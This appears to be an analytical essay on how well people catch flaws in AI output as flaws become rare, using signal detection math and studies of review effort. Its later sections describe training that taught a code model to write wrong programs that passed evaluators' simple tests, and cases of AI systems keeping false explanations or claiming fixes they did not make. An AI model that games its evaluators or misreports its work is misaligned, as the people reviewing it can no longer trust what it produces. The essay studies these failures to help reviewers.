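share of accepted outputs that are flawed = π(1 − H) / [π(1 − H) + (1 − π)(1 − F)]

The numerator is the flawed work she accepts, and the denominator is all the work she accepts. Suppose she catches half of the flawed outputs and wrongly rejects a quarter of the sound ones, much as the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study did when judging assertions. The first two base rates in the table are roughly those of DS-STAR and RADAR, and the third is hypothetical.

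| Base rate | Flawed outputs accepted, per 100 outputs | Share of accepted outputs that are flawed | Share of her objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 21 | 33% | 59% |
| 28% | 14 | 21% | 44% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 3% | 10% |

At these rates, choosing the better system helps her more than checking does. If she accepted everything from the better system without checking, 28 percent of it would be flawed, compared with the 33 percent that remains flawed after she checks the other system's work.

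The last column shows that at a base rate of 5 percent, nine out of ten of her objections are mistaken. If she pays an analyst to investigate each one, she will soon have good reason to object less often, and her hit rate will then fall below 50 percent.

### Do people still catch flaws when they are rare?

Psychologists have studied this question mostly with visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. People miss a larger share of targets when targets become rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent of the images did.

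People comparing faces on identity documents also miss more mismatches when mismatches are rarer. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites an experiment in which people missed a quarter of the mismatched faces when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly half when 10 percent were.

People miss rare cases more often even when they know the base rate. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not, after being told what share was cancerous. When the share was 10 percent, students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells. As the share rose, they missed fewer but mislabelled more non-cancerous cells, which suggests they needed less evidence to call a cell cancerous. When cancerous cells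 were rare, majority votes among seven students missed even more of them, because a majority is usually wrong when each member is wrong more than half the time.

Such a change can be sensible. If missing a flaw and rejecting sound work are equally harmful, signal detection theory gives the criterion that leads to the fewest mistakes:

c = ln[(1 − π)/π] / d′

When flaws are rare, someone who can barely tell flawed work from sound work makes the fewest mistakes by accepting nearly everything. For example, a user with a hit rate of 50 percent and a false alarm rate of 25 percent has a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.67. The criterion that minimizes her mistakes gives a hit rate of about 44 percent when 42 percent of the work is flawed, 14 percent when 28 percent is flawed, and almost zero when 5 percent is flawed. About 34, 26 and 5 percent of the work she accepts would then be flawed, instead of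 the 33, 21 and 3 percent in the table. A better system still helps her, but less than it would if her hit rate stayed constant.

People may also put less effort into checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks an AI's draft for as long as the expected benefit exceeds the cost of the time. Let κ be the average time it takes to find a flaw if there is one, R the time needed to repair it, and C the time lost if it gets through. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above

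κ / (C − R)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and C is 600, so the threshold is an AI error rate of 0.85 percent. At any error rate above this, the best amount of checking lets flaws through in 0.85 percent of all drafts. Reducing the AI's error rate therefore saves the worker time but doesn't improve the finished work until the rate falls below the threshold.

The threshold is much higher for someone who finds flaws slowly. Suppose the sales manager needs two hours on average to find a flaw, with the other figures unchanged. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 20 percent of analyses are flawed, so at 5 percent she shouldn't check at all. If 42 percent are flawed, she should spend 87 minutes on each analysis and would catch about half of the flaws. If 28 percent are flawed, she should spend 38 minutes and would catch about a quarter. In both cases, about 20 percent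 of all the analyses she receives would have flaws she misses.

The model assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate, never objects to sound work, and could find any flaw given enough time. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 5 percent, someone would have to audit 59 similar analyses and find no flaws. Lijo tested some of the model's predictions, but with an AI as the reviewer. When he told the AI that errors were a tenth as common as they were, it checked far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of drafts, compared with none when it had the true rate.

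*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* tested people who searched for target letters in images where a simulated AI had drawn boxes around the letters it identified as targets. As the AI became more accurate, people worked faster and made fewer mistakes overall, but they more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. After seeing many correct boxes, they apparently stopped looking closely at the letters inside. People may be even more tempted to stop checking a statistical method, because that takes more time and expertise than checking a letter.

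Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as a change in criterion, meaning how much evidence people need before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute it to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. A stricter criterion would at least keep people who check AI output from rejecting some sound work, but mind wandering makes them miss flaws without that benefit.

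The effect is also hard to counteract. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. The only one that led people to find more rare targets was adding short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback, and it also led to more false alarms. Epping and colleagues used a similar idea on a website where people label medical images. Only 20 percent of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells, but people missed fewer of these images when half of the practice images mixed in with them also showed cancerous cells. A company could likewise mix analyses with known flaws into its employees' work, though someone would first have to find or create those flaws.

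### Which flaws remain?

A system can also remove the flaws that are easiest to notice and leave the others. RADAR's software compares each step of an analysis with the data. If a column of countries contains only "USA" and "Canada" and the AI searches it for "United States", the software rejects the step and shows the AI the actual values. The software would also have stopped the AI from combining the two rankings without saying which entries belonged together.

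Yan and colleagues found that mistakes in transforming data, such as combining tables incorrectly, affected 12.4 percent of DS-STAR's results but only 3.7 percent of RADAR's. Mistakes in choosing which data to use barely declined, from 17.6 to 15.6 percent, so their share of silent errors rose from about 42 percent in DS-STAR to 56 percent in RADAR. These mistakes may be harder to notice, because an analysis of the wrong stores, for example, can look normal, while a faulty combination may produce an odd-looking table.

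AI reviewers may have a similar effect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI models checking clinical notes were worse at noticing omissions than at noticing other errors. If an AI reviewer removes the other errors first, a larger share of the flaws left for the user will be omissions, such as a sales analysis that ignores holidays.

People don't necessarily share this weakness. The same paper cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, with similar rates for omissions and objective errors. Virk and Liu's participants, by contrast, noticed explicit errors more often than omissions. Physicians may have a clearer idea of what belongs in a message to a patient than marketers have of what belongs in a statistical analysis.

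### Training that makes wrong programs more convincing

Training can also make a model's flaws harder to see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and developers usually train a second model to predict those judgements. They then adjust the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted scores. If people often approve of wrong answers that look right, this training can lead the model to produce more such answers.

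Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, and a set of difficult programming problems. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a second model, so they based the reward on how their evaluators worked instead. In a pilot study, the evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and Wen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest.

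The ten student programmers then judged programs from before and after this training, with ten minutes for each.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues call an approved wrong program a "false positive", but here it counts as a missed flaw. The students' hit rate, the share of wrong programs they caught, fell from about 70 to 52 percent after the AI system's training. They approved 14.3 percentage points more programs, although the share of correct programs barely changed.

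Carelessness doesn't explain the decline. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten made more wrong judgements about these programs than about those written before training, though with so few people the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

The programs had changed in ways that made the students' methods fail. Before the training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards wrong programs could pass every one. One student was certain a program was correct after it passed all four tests the student had written, but it passed only about 27 percent of the problem's full set of tests. The wrong programs were also harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first.

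This matters for non-programmers who check a program by trying it. When the shop owner enters a $100 order into her discount calculator, she is also running a simple test. A model trained this way would get better at passing such tests without necessarily getting better at calculating discounts.

One objection is that the experiment's design guaranteed the result, because a model rewarded for passing easy tests will learn to pass them. Wen and colleagues reply that their reward closely resembled human judgement. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between different evaluators. The correlation between the verdicts and the programs' correctness was only 0.49.

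That answers part of the objection, because it suggests that a reward learned from these evaluators would have had similar weaknesses. But two measures can agree with human verdicts equally often and still make different mistakes. The researchers had also designed the reward after watching the evaluators work.

Their second experiment is a better answer. It used questions about long passages of text, and the rewards came from models trained on human judgements rather than from a rule the researchers had written. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers after reading the AI's argument for one of them. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with one reward and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with the other.

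The effect depends on the reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs only for passing all the tests, the model wrote more correct programs, and approval of wrong ones rose much less. The experiment therefore shows that training can make flaws harder to detect. Whether newer models' flaws are harder to detect depends on what developers reward, and a result from a small 2024 model cannot settle that for the much larger systems of 2026.

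A falling base rate can offset a decline in detection like the students'. Suppose the false alarm rate is 25 percent and the base rate is 42 percent. By the formula for accepted flaws, if the hit rate falls from 70 to 52 percent, the flawed share of accepted work rises from 22 to 32 percent. If the base rate also falls to 28 percent, the share is about 20 percent, close to where it started.

### Can an AI point out its own doubts?

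An AI could make flaws in its work easier to find by reporting its doubts and shortcuts. A marketing manager who reads "This analysis does not account for holidays" doesn't have to notice the omission herself, only decide whether it matters, which she is well qualified to do.

However, users can't rely on an AI to report every problem, even when it has seen the evidence. In one exchange that Leith describes, the user couldn't find a file that had never existed, and Claude said that the file existed only in its own working environment. Moments later, Claude ran the user's command in that environment and got the same "file not found" error, but it never withdrew its explanation.

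In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked an older model, GPT-4o, to repair three functions. It returned them unchanged, with a confident statement that it had fixed the problem. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often AI systems make such false reports.

Omissions are particularly difficult because the AI can't report doubts about something it never considered, such as holidays. A fixed list of questions about each analysis might help, but someone who knows the subject would have to write it.

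A warning is useful only if it appears more often on flawed work than on sound work. Suppose an AI attaches a warning to 60 percent of its flawed analyses and 10 percent of its sound ones. A user who rejects every analysis with a warning has a hit rate of 60 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, even if she understands nothing about the method. If 28 percent of all the analyses are flawed, about 15 percent of the ones she accepts are flawed. If the AI instead attaches warnings to 30 percent of both kinds, 28 percent of the ones she accepts are flawed, the same as if she accepted everything.

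People also have to use the warnings well. When Bo and colleagues highlighted uncertain words, people rejected more correct advice as well as more incorrect advice. A specific statement about holidays might work better, because a marketer can judge it. It could also do harm if she assumes a list of three disclosed shortcuts is complete and stops looking for others.
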